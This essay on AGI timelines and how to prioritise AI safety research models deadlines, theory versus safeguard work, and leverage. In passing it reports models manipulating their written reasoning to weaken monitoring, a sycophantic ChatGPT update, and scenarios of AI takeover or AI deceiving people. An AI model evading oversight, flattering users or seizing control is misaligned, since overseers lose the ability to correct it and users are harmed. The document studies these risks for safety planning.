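Hisano and Sornette (2012) found something similar in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*. Of the 144 conjectures they studied, mathematicians had settled 60 by January 2012. About 1% of the open ones were settled each year, which gives a half-life of 69 years. The agreement between the two studies is weaker evidence than it seems, because both took their lists from Wikipedia. Hisano and Sornette also warn that their list probably omits many conjectures that were settled within a few years or decades, since problems become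 famous partly by staying unsolved. This omission makes research look slower than it is. The number of mathematicians has also grown so much that we can't tell from the data how long a field of constant size would take. The waiting times are for human mathematicians, but Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that AI models began to settle such problems too in 2026.

After researchers finish a theory, engineers still have to put it to use. *Basic research to world-changing applications can take 6 months* (Roberts, 2019) reports that a panel of prize-winning scientists estimated the time from basic research to application at anywhere from six months to fifty years. The chemist Ben Feringa gave the example of the smartphone, which relies on science from the 1940s and 1950s.

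Medicine has a more exact figure for the delay from research to practice, 17 years, but it is much less reliable than it seems. *How long does biomedical research take?* reports that three studies all arrived at 17 years while measuring different parts of the process. *The answer is 17 years, what is the question* (Morris, Wooding and Grant, 2011) reviewed 23 papers on such delays and found few that were comparable.

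The delay can also shrink in an emergency. *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application* discusses how it might fall from 17 years to 17 months, and the first Covid vaccines reached the public within about a year. Governments paid for trials and factories to proceed at the same time instead of one after the other. They could not have shortened the earlier decades of work on messenger RNA and coronaviruses in the same way. An AI emergency might similarly speed up the testing and adoption of an existing theory but do little to speed up the development of a new one.

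Science|Business' *Basic research takes an average of 3.7 years to be cited* (2023) covers 6,671 European Research Council projects and gives a much shorter figure, an average of 3.7 years between the publication of a finding and its appearance in a patent application. But the count starts only when the research is complete, and it leaves out the 60% of projects that no patent application had cited.

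None of these cases is very close to alignment. The medical delay includes clinical trials and regulators' decisions, while an AI company could try out a new theory on its next model, so getting from theory to use may be fairly quick. Getting to the theory could take longer than settling a conjecture, because a conjecture is already a precise statement and alignment researchers still lack good definitions of a goal or a belief. They do have one advantage over mathematicians, since they don't need to prove a particular theorem and could use any theory that works.

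In *The Plan*, written in late 2021, the independent alignment researcher John Wentworth expected to have a workable framework for the theory of agents in about five years. He gave his whole plan a better than even chance of succeeding before AGI, although his median estimate for AGI's arrival was only 10 to 15 years away. He thought that if time ran short, he would need 18 to 24 months to build something from whatever theory existed by then.

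His plan has clear serial depth. It starts with abstraction, the question of which high-level summaries of the world any intelligent system would find useful. Wentworth wanted to answer this first because many other questions depended on it, including how to tell whether an AI system has a notion of human values. Four years later, in *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), he reported one major result, called natural latents. In a gas, for example, chaotic collisions soon wipe out almost everything an observer knew about the individual molecules, but the total energy stays the same, and the observer can estimate it from any part of the gas. Natural latents are a general mathematical description of summaries like this.

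Wentworth thought natural latents were arguably the only rigorous foothold on the core problem so far. He was looking for the next one but did not know what it would be. A commenter under the update thought this was slow progress for someone who had expected to be much closer, but said they had not followed the work in detail since mid-2024. This is one case, and the research continues, but Wentworth is an optimist about foundational research, and after four of his five years he was still working on the first item of his plan.

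### Whether an insight could come suddenly

Averages may be a poor guide if theory advances in jumps. When MIRI (2024) announced that it would put policy ahead of research, a reader objected that the institute was giving up too early, because someone might solve technical alignment within ten years, perhaps much sooner. The reader cited special relativity as an example. Physicists had spent decades looking for the ether, the medium they believed carried light. Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré had many of the theory's ideas but kept the old notions of space and time. Then Einstein published the theory in 1905, along with several other breakthroughs. The reader added that Newton and Darwin had also transformed their subjects with work that seemed to come from nowhere.

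On this view, slow progress so far is weak evidence of how hard alignment is, because hardly anyone has tried to solve it. The reader guessed that only 10 to 20 people had developed original approaches, and that many of them shared the same assumptions. *PSA*, by two safety researchers, likewise reports little work that was unarguably a direct attempt to align superintelligence.

The historical examples took years or decades to develop, even though they can look sudden. Newton had his first great ideas about gravity in the 1660s and published the *Principia* in 1687. Darwin worked out natural selection in the late 1830s, about twenty years before *On the Origin of Species*. Einstein began wondering what it would be like to chase a beam of light when he was sixteen. He reached special relativity ten years later and general relativity ten years after that. The same is largely true of recent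 biology. The Conversation's *New study confirms what scientists already know* traces eight important laboratory techniques, including the gene-editing tool CRISPR, back to earlier basic research that people tend to overlook.

Much of the preparation for solving alignment may already be done. Researchers have been thinking about the problem for more than twenty years, and the missing idea could come next month. But they cannot tell how far they have to go, just as physicists in 1890 could not have known that special relativity was fifteen years away.

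The objection is stronger as an argument about hiring. More researchers can't speed up one person's chain of thought, but they can pursue many chains at once. Suppose each original approach has a 2% chance of producing the key insight in the next few years, independently of the others. Ten approaches then have a combined chance of 18%, and fifty have 64%. But if all fifty rest on the same mistaken assumption, their combined chance may be hardly better than that of one. Trammell similarly suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr, who disagreed with each other.

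Premise 2 is therefore too pessimistic about the search for new ideas, provided that funders can find people who think differently from those already in the field. It is more plausible for the work of developing an idea, testing it and fitting it to real AI systems. If Wentworth is right that this work takes 18 to 24 months, and AGI arrives at the end of 2030, an insight would have to come by about the end of 2028 to be useful.

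## The chance that research finishes first

If AGI is certain to arrive in eight years, a four-year programme of research will be in time and a sixteen-year one will not. In practice forecasters can offer only a spread of dates. If *T* is the number of years until AGI arrives, a programme that takes *L* years is in time with probability

$$P(\text{in time}) = P(T > L)$$

This is the share of a person's timeline beyond *L* years, and it can differ greatly between two people with the same median.

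Take a forecaster whose median is eight years and whose timeline is lognormal. On such a timeline, arrival in less than half the median time is exactly as likely as arrival in more than twice the median time. A parameter σ sets the spread. If σ is 0.5, there is about a two-thirds chance that AGI arrives between 5 and 13 years from now. If σ is 1.0, the same two-thirds covers everything from 3 to 22 years. The chance of being in time is

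$$P(T > L) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln(8/L)}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve.

| Length of programme | In time if σ = 0.5 | In time if σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 92% | 76% |
| 8 years | 50% | 50% |
| 16 years | 8% | 24% |

Wider uncertainty about when AGI will arrive lowers the quick programme's chance of finishing first, because it makes very early arrival more likely. It also makes very late arrival more likely, which triples the slow programme's chance. "Nobody knows when AGI will come" is therefore a poor argument against slow research. Only the part of premise 1 about early arrival counts against the theory team. Even so, with a 24% chance of finishing first, the slow programme will probably finish too late.

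Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of UK AISI, told Tom Reed of the 80,000 Hours Podcast in June 2026 that he expected superintelligence in roughly two to three years, but that it could take 10 to 20. By his estimate, the chance that a 15-year research programme finishes first depends on how likely the slow end of that range is, and hardly at all on his best guess.

The length of the research is uncertain as well. If it is also lognormal, with median *M*, and independent of the arrival date, then

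$$P(L < T) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln(8/M)}{\sqrt{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_L^2}}\right)$$

If the slow programme has a median length of 16 years and both spreads are 0.5, its chance of finishing first rises from 8% to 16%, because the research might go unexpectedly well. But John Wentworth's slow progress is a reason to fear that a 16-year median is too short.

The two dates may not be independent either. Soares argues in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* that most research that helps people direct AI systems probably also helps them build more capable ones. He thinks a science of AI would make AI more powerful well before it solved alignment. If he is right, the theory team's progress would bring the deadline closer, and its chance of finishing first would be lower than the formula gives.

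### What finishing in time is worth

A slow programme can be the better choice despite worse odds if its result is worth much more. The two imaginary teams from the start of the report make the trade-off easy to calculate. The theory team needs fifteen years, and its finished theory is worth 1, meaning that it removes the whole danger. The safeguard team needs two years, and its monitor is worth 0.3. Suppose that AGI has the same chance *h* of arriving in each year, provided it has not arrived already. The probability that it stays away for *t* years is then $e^{-ht}$, and the teams score

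$$V_{\text{theory}} = e^{-15h} \qquad V_{\text{monitor}} = 0.3\,e^{-2h}$$

| Yearly chance of arrival | Median wait | Theory | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13.9 years | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| 9.3% | 7.5 years | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 6.9 years | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| 20% | 3.5 years | 0.05 | 0.20 |

When the yearly chance rises from 5% to 20%, the theory loses almost nine-tenths of its expected value, while the monitor loses about a quarter. The two teams' work has equal expected value when the yearly chance is about 9.3%.

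These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured what either kind of work is worth. The result is very sensitive to the value of 0.3 assigned to the monitor. If the monitor is worth only 0.1, the tie moves to 17.7% a year, or a median wait of about four years. If it is worth 0.6, the tie moves to 3.9%, or a median of almost eighteen years. Two funders with identical timelines could therefore reasonably choose different teams if they value the monitor differently.

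The example assumes that a finished theory is certain to work, which favors the theory team. If the theory has a 50% chance of working, the tie again falls to 3.9%.

The calculation also favours the monitor by ignoring that its value may shrink as AI improves. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, reports in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that the company can rely less and less on one of its main safeguards, reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. This is partly because models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and partly because they can do more without writing any of it down. If the imaginary monitor lost about 10% of its remaining value each year after completion, the teams would tie at 13.5% instead of 9.3%. Pachocki doesn't conclude that theory should come first. He thinks researchers are unlikely to find a satisfactory theory of how AI systems generalise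 (how they behave in situations unlike their training) any time soon without help from more powerful AI. For now, he considers the ability to test alignment methods arguably more important than the methods themselves.

The assumption of a constant yearly chance also matters, because it leaves a lot of probability on distant dates. With a median of eight years, as in the earlier example, the theory is ahead by 0.27 to 0.25 if the chance of arrival is constant. On the lognormal timeline it is behind, by 0.26 to 0.28 with σ at 1.0 and by 0.10 to 0.30 with σ at 0.5. The median is the same in all three cases, so a funder can't make this choice from the median alone.

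Other disasters can also make slow work useless. As Cotton-Barratt points out, people may not be around to face a later risk, or unforeseen events may ruin their preparations. This acts like a discount rate on work whose benefits come late. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) uses a standard rate of 2% a year. In the two-team example, this rate is added to *h*. A funder who puts the yearly chance of AGI at 8% would switch from preferring the theory team to preferring the safeguard team once the discount is included.

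Cook and Corlouer's model also drops the assumption that research is either finished or worthless. Its central quantity is the chance that AGI goes well:

$$P(\text{success}) = \int_0^\infty p(t)\,s(t)\,e^{-\delta t}\,dt$$

Here *p(t)* is the probability density of arrival at time *t*, *s(t)* is the chance of success if AGI arrives then, and δ is the discount rate. In this model, *s* is an S-shaped function of how prepared people are. Early work barely raises the chance of success, work near the middle of the curve raises it steeply, and later work adds little. A theory that is useless until complete is an extreme case in which the curve is a vertical step.

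*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) instead models risk as falling in a straight line. Its guess is that superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of alignment work would remove about one percentage point. On that assumption, no single date matters much. If the line starts today and the median arrival is eight years away, the expected risk on arrival is about 41% if σ is 0.5 and 38% if it is 1.0. That increase in σ tripled the sixteen-year programme's chances, but it hardly matters here because every extra year of work helps by the same amount. The argument against slow research needs risk to fall in something closer to a step, so it depends heavily on premise 3.

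### Whether the deadline is hard

Both examples treat the arrival of AGI as a hard deadline, where work finished the day before has its full value and work finished the day after has none. With a soft deadline, late work still helps, though usually less the later it comes. Premise 4 is that the deadline is hard.

Kokotajlo argues in *The date of AI Takeover* that planners should care about the point of no return, when people trying to reduce the risk lose most of their ability to do so. That point may be a better deadline for research than the arrival of AGI, and it can come well before the harm. In one of his examples, a company has safely confined a superhuman AI but nobody knows how to align it, and rivals who cannot be persuaded of the danger are about to build their own. The takeover might be years away, but it is already too late to prevent it. In another, the point of no return comes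 before AGI exists, because AI that is good at little except persuasion has made politics so tribal that governments no longer take the risk seriously.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) explains that a system of controls can become inadequate well before anything fails, a pattern safety engineers know from ordinary accidents. Weaknesses build up until an event exposes several at once. The paper recommends regular audits to find them early, since an accident would reveal them too late.

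The last chance could also come after AGI. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, distinguishes the date when AGI becomes technically deployable from the date when somebody deploys it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI becomes available, because researchers can then study the actual system. The last chance might instead come with the arrival of what Ajeya Cotra calls self-sufficient AI, in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* Such AI would have enough factories, mines and robots to maintain itself and grow without human labour. Until then, AI systems would need people to keep the power on, which would give people some leverage over them, though perhaps not much if the systems can pay or deceive the workers.

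If the yearly chance of arrival is constant, moving a hard deadline one year earlier or later changes both teams' scores by the same proportion, so the same team stays ahead. This no longer holds once the extra time exceeds the monitor's two-year lead time, because the monitor is then certain to be ready and its score cannot rise further. If people could still change course five years after AGI arrived, and the yearly chance of arrival was 10%, the theory would score 0.37 and the monitor 0.30.

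### The case for irreversible failure

In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines the claim that people must get alignment right the first time. He ties it to the first moment at which an AI could take over the world if it tried, which people might not recognize when it comes. Until then, people are safe because AI systems lack the power to take over. After that, people's safety depends on what those systems choose to do, and if one chooses to take over, nobody gets to try again.

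Soares concludes that for at least some parts of an AI's design, people will have to rely on a theory that works on its first high-stakes use. Irving points out that when a capabilities experiment produces a weak model, the developers notice and try again, but they may not be able to undo a serious enough alignment failure.

Irving also doubts that today's evidence will carry over, since all of it comes from models that are still below human level in important respects. He expects behaviour to change markedly once models surpass the people supervising them. At Google DeepMind, for example, his team trained a model called Sparrow to answer factual questions without being racist, then trained it on poetry. It still answered questions properly, but it was willing to write horribly racist poems. The good behaviour had not spread to the new kind of task, so the team had to correct the model's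 poetry separately. They could do so because the model was harmless, but Irving worries about the same kind of surprise in a dangerous one.

Carlsmith accepts much of this but thinks the phrase "first critical try" can make the problem sound harder than it is. Drinking from a new bottle of water is a critical try, since the water could be poisoned, but people don't worry because poison is so unlikely. People also got the moon landing right the first time, after learning what they needed in similar but less dangerous conditions. Carlsmith thinks the important question is whether researchers can learn enough from weaker AI systems, especially if those systems are trying to mislead them.

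He also thinks people may be able to keep the rest of the world strong enough that no single AI could take over. It would be harder to stop a group of AI systems from gaining that ability together. Defending against a superintelligent hacker may require another superintelligent system, and the defenders might one day cooperate with the attackers. So people can partly choose whether the critical moment arrives, but using AI systems as defenders, the most obvious way to avoid it, creates a similar moment.

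### The case for gradual correction

OpenAI once expected AGI to arrive in a single dramatic moment. According to its *How we think about safety and alignment*, it now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and believes the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. On this view, developers get many tries, and only the last one before people lose control has to succeed without a trial run.

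Developers have corrected mistakes after putting a model into use. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that an update released on 25 April 2025 made ChatGPT flatter its users and encourage their anger and impulsive plans, and that the company began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a more advanced case, in which limited use inside the company exposed failures that its tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and safeguards, and then restored limited access.

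MIRI's *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”* criticizes OpenAI for not making clear what it means by "continuous" progress, and for relying on unproven assumptions in its plan for superintelligence. The criticism about continuity is a good one, because even if progress is gradual, new systems could arrive too quickly for developers to learn from each. In both of OpenAI's cases, the company could also still withdraw the model. These cases are good evidence that developers can repair mistakes while they remain in charge, but few of OpenAI's critics would deny that.

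Society could also recover from failures that developers miss. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change society slowly. They want the main defence against catastrophe to be resilience, meaning the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. Their best example, in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), is the early internet. Fifteen-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines, and computer worms did billions of dollars of damage. Defenders caught up by testing software automatically, repairing flaws faster and paying people to report them.

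That essay is mostly about people misusing AI, though, and Kapoor and Narayanan do not expect a smooth transition by default. People are still in charge of repairs after a worm wrecks a computer network, but recovery would be much harder if the AI system were working to prevent it.

Partial losses of control are also possible. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) distinguishes several levels of control and illustrates them with a tourist stuck in traffic on the way to the airport. The tourist may miss the flight but still save most of the holiday by booking a later one. People might similarly lose control of one AI system, or one company's systems, and keep enough control elsewhere to contain the damage. They would need to be able to set new goals after the first plan fails, and a hostile superintelligence would have strong reasons to take that ability away.

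### How late is too late

A deadline can be soft even if each possible catastrophe is permanent, because the danger may be spread over time. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models the period between two of the AI Futures Project's milestones, the Automated Coder and Top-Expert-Dominating AI. At full speed the period lasts 18 months. Throughout it there is some chance each month of an irreversible loss of control, given that none has happened yet. If these monthly rates add up to *H*, the probability of catastrophe is

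$$P(\text{catastrophe}) = 1 - e^{-H}$$

Li Gan, an economist, sets *H* at about 1.39 for the whole period, which gives a 75% probability of catastrophe. The figure comes from the AI Futures Project's judgement, not from a measurement. If a new safeguard halves the remaining danger and is ready at the start, the probability falls to 50%. If it is ready when half of *H* has gone by, the probability falls only to 65%. A safeguard that arrives a few months after the start is still well worth having.

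At a yearly chance of 20%, the median wait for AGI is three and a half years, so the theory team's fifteen-year project would typically finish more than eleven years late. The theory would match the monitor's score only if late work by either team kept about 18% of its full value. That would be reasonable for a funder who saw almost a one-in-five chance that people would still need the theory and could still change course more than a decade after AGI arrived. If the dangerous period lasts 18 months, as in Gan's scenario, a soft deadline helps the safeguard team but does almost nothing for the theory team.

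## Whether to plan for early or late arrival

The comparison of the theory team with the safeguard team counted each arrival date only by its probability. A planner also needs to know how much good the work would do if AGI did arrive on that date. People in AI safety call this leverage. The value of preparing for a date is the product of the two:

$$\text{value of preparing} = \text{probability of the date} \times \text{leverage at that date}$$

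If an hour of work would do ten times as much good if advanced AI arrives early as it would if AI arrives late, a 10% chance of early arrival deserves slightly more attention than a 90% chance of late arrival. So it can make sense to spend years preparing for an early arrival that probably won't happen.

### Ord's advice in 2014

Toby Ord's Global Priorities Project article gave a strong reason to wait. People are poor at judging how likely distant threats are and what would reduce them, a problem Ord called nearsightedness. A researcher who spends a decade on making self-improving AI safer may then learn that AI was not the greatest danger, that she chose the wrong part of the problem, that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway, or that regulation mattered more. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done early was worth less than a tenth as much as the same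 research done later.

Some other kinds of work are more valuable early. One is course setting, or finding out whether the whole effort is heading in the right direction, because earlier corrections save more effort. Another is self-improvement, such as getting a degree or running an organisation better, because people who gain an ability early can use it for longer. Ord's third example was growth, or work that increases the labour or money available later. He thought an hour of recruiting could well produce a hundred hours of later work, since recruits bring in more recruits until the people who are easiest to interest have all joined.

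He therefore advised people to focus on these three in the coming decade and leave more of the research on specific risks for later. Money, influence and supporters keep their value even if the plan changes. He made an exception for early research that wins academic respect for the field or shows whether a risk is credible, but he valued such research mainly for its effects on direction and growth.

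All this assumed that there were decades left. Ord relied on a survey of 174 experts whose median date for roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among the leading AI researchers. Growth is much less useful over a short period, because a movement that grows by 20% a year becomes about 240 times as large in thirty years but only 1.7 times as large in three. Nearsightedness is also less of a problem, since a researcher preparing for 2028 can study systems that probably resemble the dangerous ones. Ord's factors therefore favour specific research if AGI is close.

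### Why extra effort counts for more before an early arrival

A year after Ord's article, Cotton-Barratt added a reason to prepare for early arrival even if it is unlikely. Only people working now can help if AGI comes early, while many more people will have time to prepare for a late arrival. A year of work now is therefore a larger share of the total preparation for an early arrival than for a late one. How much this matters depends on how quickly the returns to extra work diminish.

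In an earlier essay, Cotton-Barratt worked this out for problems whose difficulty nobody knows even to the nearest power of ten. He assumed that people solve such a problem once their total effort reaches some threshold, and get nothing before that. The threshold lies somewhere between *x* and *y*, and each doubling of effort within that range is equally likely to reach it. The chance that a total effort of *z* is enough is then

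$$P(\text{solved}) = \frac{\ln(z/x)}{\ln(y/x)}$$

One more unit of effort raises this chance by the slope of the curve:

$$\frac{dP}{dz} = \frac{1}{z\,\ln(y/x)}$$

The logarithm is a constant, so the value of an extra unit of effort is inversely proportional to the total effort. Suppose a problem needs somewhere between 100 and 100,000 researcher-years. If the field has done 1,000 by the time AGI arrives, one more researcher-year adds about 0.0145 percentage points to the chance of success. If it has done 10,000, one more adds a tenth as much.

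*Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* (finm, 2024) points out that the extra chance of success also depends on how wide the range of possible difficulties is. Doubling the total effort adds 30 percentage points if the difficulties span a factor of ten, but only 10 points if they span a factor of a thousand. People who plan around a single best guess may therefore be too confident that a little more effort will solve the problem. Cotton-Barratt replied that a best guess can also make people too pessimistic, if it implies that they will fail and they overlook the chance that the problem is easier than it looks. This uncertainty affects the value of all the work much more than it affects the choice of which arrival date to plan for. If the difficulty spans six powers of ten for one date and three for the other, the comparison changes by only a factor of two.

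### Cotton-Barratt's two models

In 2015 Cotton-Barratt compared the value *v* of a little extra work on two problems. *S* was the problem of making AI safe if it arrived soon, within twenty years, and *L* was the same problem if it arrived in the five decades after that. His first model assumes that work done today has no effect on how much work others do later:

$$\frac{v(S)}{v(L)} = \frac{p(S)}{p(L)} \times \frac{n(S)}{n(L)} \times \frac{r(L)}{r(S)}$$

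Here *p* is the probability of facing each problem, *n* is the relevance of work done now (which allows for nearsightedness), and *r* is the total effort each problem will have received by the time people need a solution. The last ratio, for *r*, is inverted because extra work is worth less when the total is larger.

Cotton-Barratt collected estimates of these ratios from colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, eight for the probabilities and five for each of the others.

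| Ratio | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, early to late | 0.22 | 0.17–1.7 |
| Relevance of present work, early to late | 1.5 | 0.5–3 |
| Total effort by the time of need, late to early | 10 | 1.4–30 |
| Effort so far, late to early | 3 | 1–10 |

With the medians, the model gives

$$0.22 \times 1.5 \times 10 = 3.3$$

So extra work aimed at early arrival was worth about three times as much as extra work aimed at late arrival, even though his colleagues thought late arrival was four to five times as likely.

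His second model makes the opposite assumption, that work attracts more work. If the effort so far is *h* and the total grows exponentially at rate *g*, it reaches $he^{gt}$ after *t* years. Someone who adds one unit today raises the total by a fraction 1/*h*, and it stays higher by that fraction for good. Because the chance of success grows with the logarithm of effort, this boost is worth the same whenever AGI arrives. Only the probabilities and the effort so far matter:

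$$\frac{v(S)}{v(L)} = \frac{p(S)}{p(L)} \times \frac{h(L)}{h(S)} = 0.22 \times 3 = 0.66$$

Work aimed at late arrival is now about one and a half times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt meant the models to err in different directions and thought the truth probably lay between them. He tentatively concluded that the field should do more to prepare for early arrival. He also thought it might be doing too little because few people want to spend twenty years on a danger that will probably look imaginary afterwards.

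The results depend heavily on whose estimates are used. Combining the most extreme figures from each list gives a range of 0.12 to 153 for the first model and 0.17 to 17 for the second. The results also depend heavily on the assumption of logarithmic returns, as Cotton-Barratt acknowledged. If the chance of success grew with the square root of effort instead, the tenfold difference in total effort would contribute a factor of only about 3.2, and the first model would give 1.04, practically a tie.

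### What "soon" means now

Forecasters now think early arrival much more likely than Cotton-Barratt's colleagues did. If it is exactly as likely as late arrival, the probability ratio is 1, and the models give

$$1 \times 1.5 \times 10 = 15 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 1 \times 3 = 3$$

Both now favour preparing for early arrival, and they do so whenever early arrival is more than a third as likely as late arrival. If those are the only two possibilities, this means early arrival has a probability of more than one in four.

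This is little help with the choice people face at the end of 2026, because Cotton-Barratt's "soon" ran until 2035 and so includes nearly all the forecasts that now divide the field. A funder deciding whether to prepare for 2027 or 2035 would find both dates in the same group. He said that readers could move the cutoff without changing the structure of the analysis, but they would need new estimates for every ratio.

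The effort ratio, for example, would probably be smaller. If the field's effort has always grown by 20% a year, the total by the end of 2035 will be about 4.3 times the total by the end of 2027, not ten times. Nobody seems to have collected new estimates of relevance for dates this close together.

The formula has a more serious problem when applied to foundational research, because it assumes that even a small total effort has some chance of success. In his essay on unknown difficulty, Cotton-Barratt gave the exception of a task that includes a predictable part requiring 1,000 units of effort, so any smaller effort has no chance. Research with a lot of serial depth has a similar minimum, measured in years.

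In 2015 this hardly mattered, because "soon" could mean up to twenty years away. Cotton-Barratt could reasonably suggest that people worried about early arrival should look for solutions to the value-loading problem, which is how to give an AI system the values its makers want. But a chain of research steps that takes twelve years cannot be finished by 2035, let alone 2027. Such work has no leverage at either date unless partial results are useful. The argument for preparing for early arrival therefore mainly supports near-term safety research.

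### Forethought's three scenarios

*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, a rough research note by Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill, compares three dates by which AI might be able to do all AI research and development without people. Forethought, a group that studies how the world should prepare for advanced AI, published it in January 2026.

If this happens by the end of 2027, they expect a leading American company to get there first and AI to improve very quickly afterwards, mainly through better software. Governments would have adopted little AI and have no binding international agreements about it. People working on AI safety would have plenty of money from investments in AI companies but too little time to spend most of it well.

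If arrival comes by the end of 2035, an American project would probably still lead, but China might have overtaken it, especially if it could make its own advanced chips. Today's leading companies might no longer be ahead. Institutions would have had almost a decade to get used to AI at least as good as that of early 2026.

Taylor and MacAskill think China and the United States are about equally likely to lead in AI by 2045. They expect AI to improve more slowly after it takes over the research, so people might have a long time to use human-level AI for safety work. The safety community would have had almost twenty more years to learn and save money, but it might have few good ways to spend it if most AI development had moved to China.

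They also separate two ways of doing good. Takeover impact comes from making an AI takeover less likely. Trajectory impact comes from making the future better if there is no takeover, for example by preventing a small group from using AI to seize power. Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, the newsletter version of the note, gives the formula:

$$\Delta EV = (P_x - P_b)K_b + P_x(K_x - K_b)$$

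*P* is the chance of avoiding takeover, and *K* is the value of the future if people avoid it, on a scale where 1 is the best achievable future and 0 is a future after takeover. The subscript *b* stands for what happens by default and *x* for what happens if people use their resources as well as possible. The first term is takeover impact and the second is trajectory impact.

Under the formula, a large reduction in risk is not enough to make a date important, because preventing a takeover is worth less if the future would have gone badly anyway, perhaps under a dictator. To compare the dates, Taylor and MacAskill each estimated the chance of a very good future by multiplying four probabilities. Each probability assumes that there has been no AI takeover and that the outcomes in the rows above it have gone well. The columns give their estimates for 2027, 2035 and 2045.

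| Condition | Taylor | MacAskill |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people control almost everything: avoided | 76%, 80%, 75% | 80.1%, 86.5%, 80.1% |
| Other global catastrophes: avoided | 97%, 96%, 95% | 98.5%, 97%, 95.5% |
| Enough people with good enough values have power | 57%, 65%, 55% | 16%, 19.5%, 13.7% |
| People reflect well and can trade with those who disagree | 50%, 55%, 40% | 34.5%, 41.6%, 40.1% |
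| Published product | 0.21, 0.27, 0.14 | 0.044, 0.068, 0.043 |

Both preferred 2035. They valued the future in that scenario about 30–50% more than in the 2027 scenario, and 55–90% more than in the 2045 scenario. The main problem with an early date was the risk that a few people would seize extreme power during very fast progress. The main problem with a late date was that authoritarian governments, particularly China's, would have more influence.

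These figures imply that, leaving aside how likely each date is, someone who could reduce the risk of takeover by one percentage point if the date is 2035 should focus on 2027 only if they could reduce the risk by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 points in that case.

Taylor and MacAskill think that researchers and policymakers who know the field well and can start at once may pass this test. Skilled people would be scarce in the 2027 scenario, so each could make a large difference. Funders are less likely to pass it, because new organisations could not absorb tens of billions of dollars so quickly. If the date is 2035, funders can increase their spending gradually and may be able to pay for large numbers of AI workers, without the delay of finding and training people. Taylor and MacAskill therefore advise direct workers to plan for the shorter end of a range from two to ten years, and funders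 for the longer end.

Taylor and MacAskill tentatively favour 2045 for trajectory impact, because improvements to the future matter only if people avoid takeover, which they think is more likely with a later date. More people would have worked on the problem by then, and slower progress would give institutions more warning. They couldn't tell whether a later date would make the improvements themselves easier or harder. They add that early arrival might be safer than it looks, because present AI systems learn from human writing and so understand human values well. A later kind of AI might learn in some other way.

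### Testing Forethought's estimates

Taylor's four probabilities for 2045 multiply to 0.157, not the published 0.14. Correcting this makes her estimate of the future's value about 75% higher for 2035 than for 2045, instead of 93%. MacAskill's unrounded figures give 62%. So 2035 still has the advantage, but it is more like 60–75% than 55–90%.

The last two conditions are a bigger weakness, because nearly all the difference between the dates comes from them. On the first two conditions alone, 2035 beats 2027 by only 4% on Taylor's numbers and 6% on MacAskill's, and it beats 2045 by 8% and 10%. Taylor calls her numbers for the last two "illegible guesses", and MacAskill says he is particularly unsure about the fourth. They also disagree widely about the third. For 2027, Taylor puts the chance that enough people with good values have power at 57%, and MacAskill at 16%.

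Disagreement about the level matters less than it might seem, because only the ratios between dates affect the choice. Two people with very different views of the future both ranked 2035 highest, which is somewhat reassuring, but they wrote the note together and shared arguments, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. They say they could easily have ranked the earliest date highest on a different day, and that their main point is the need to consider the value of the future at all.

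Their assumptions about China matter too. Taylor puts the chance that China gains a decisive advantage over all other countries at 10%, 30% and 50% for the three dates. She thinks such an advantage would have about a 50% chance of leading to extreme concentration of power, compared with 22%, 10% and 7% for an American advantage. If a Chinese advantage were no more dangerous than an American one, the chance of avoiding extreme concentration would be highest in 2045, at 94%, compared with about 92% in 2035. Taylor's overall ranking would still favour 2035 because of her last two guesses.

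The argument about growing resources is weaker than it first appears. Forethought assumes that the effective altruism movement, which funds much of the work on AI safety, might keep growing by 10–25% a year. At that rate, its resources would grow two- to sixfold between 2027 and 2035. The evidence comes from 2015 to 2021, and the figure for money excludes $16.5 billion connected with FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that later collapsed. Forethought calculates that the rest grew by 24% a year, but growth from $10 billion to $29.5 billion over six years is closer to 20%.

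Growth raises a funder's leverage at a later date only if the funder's resources grow faster than total resources. On Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic model, an extra unit of effort is worth 1 divided by the total effort. If a funder's money and everyone else's both grow sixfold, the funder has six times as much to spend, but each dollar does a sixth as much good. Forethought recognises that governments and other donors will probably spend more by 2035, which makes it harder for a funder's share to grow. The better argument for funders is that money is difficult to spend well in a hurry.

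Finally, Forethought deliberately left out how likely each date is, and accounting for this can reverse its advice. A funder persuaded by the AI Futures Project's November forecast might well think 2027 twice as likely as 2035. Planning for 2035 would then be better only if the funder could reduce takeover risk by about a third to a half more in a 2035 scenario than in a 2027 one. That is quite possible for a foundation with billions of dollars that it cannot spend in a year, but a small donor who can pay a few researchers immediately probably has no such advantage.

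When Forethought published the note, the end of 2027 was almost two years away. By December 2026 it was about a year away, and a new project could easily take that long to become useful. Leverage cannot keep rising as the date gets closer, because eventually there is too little time to do anything.
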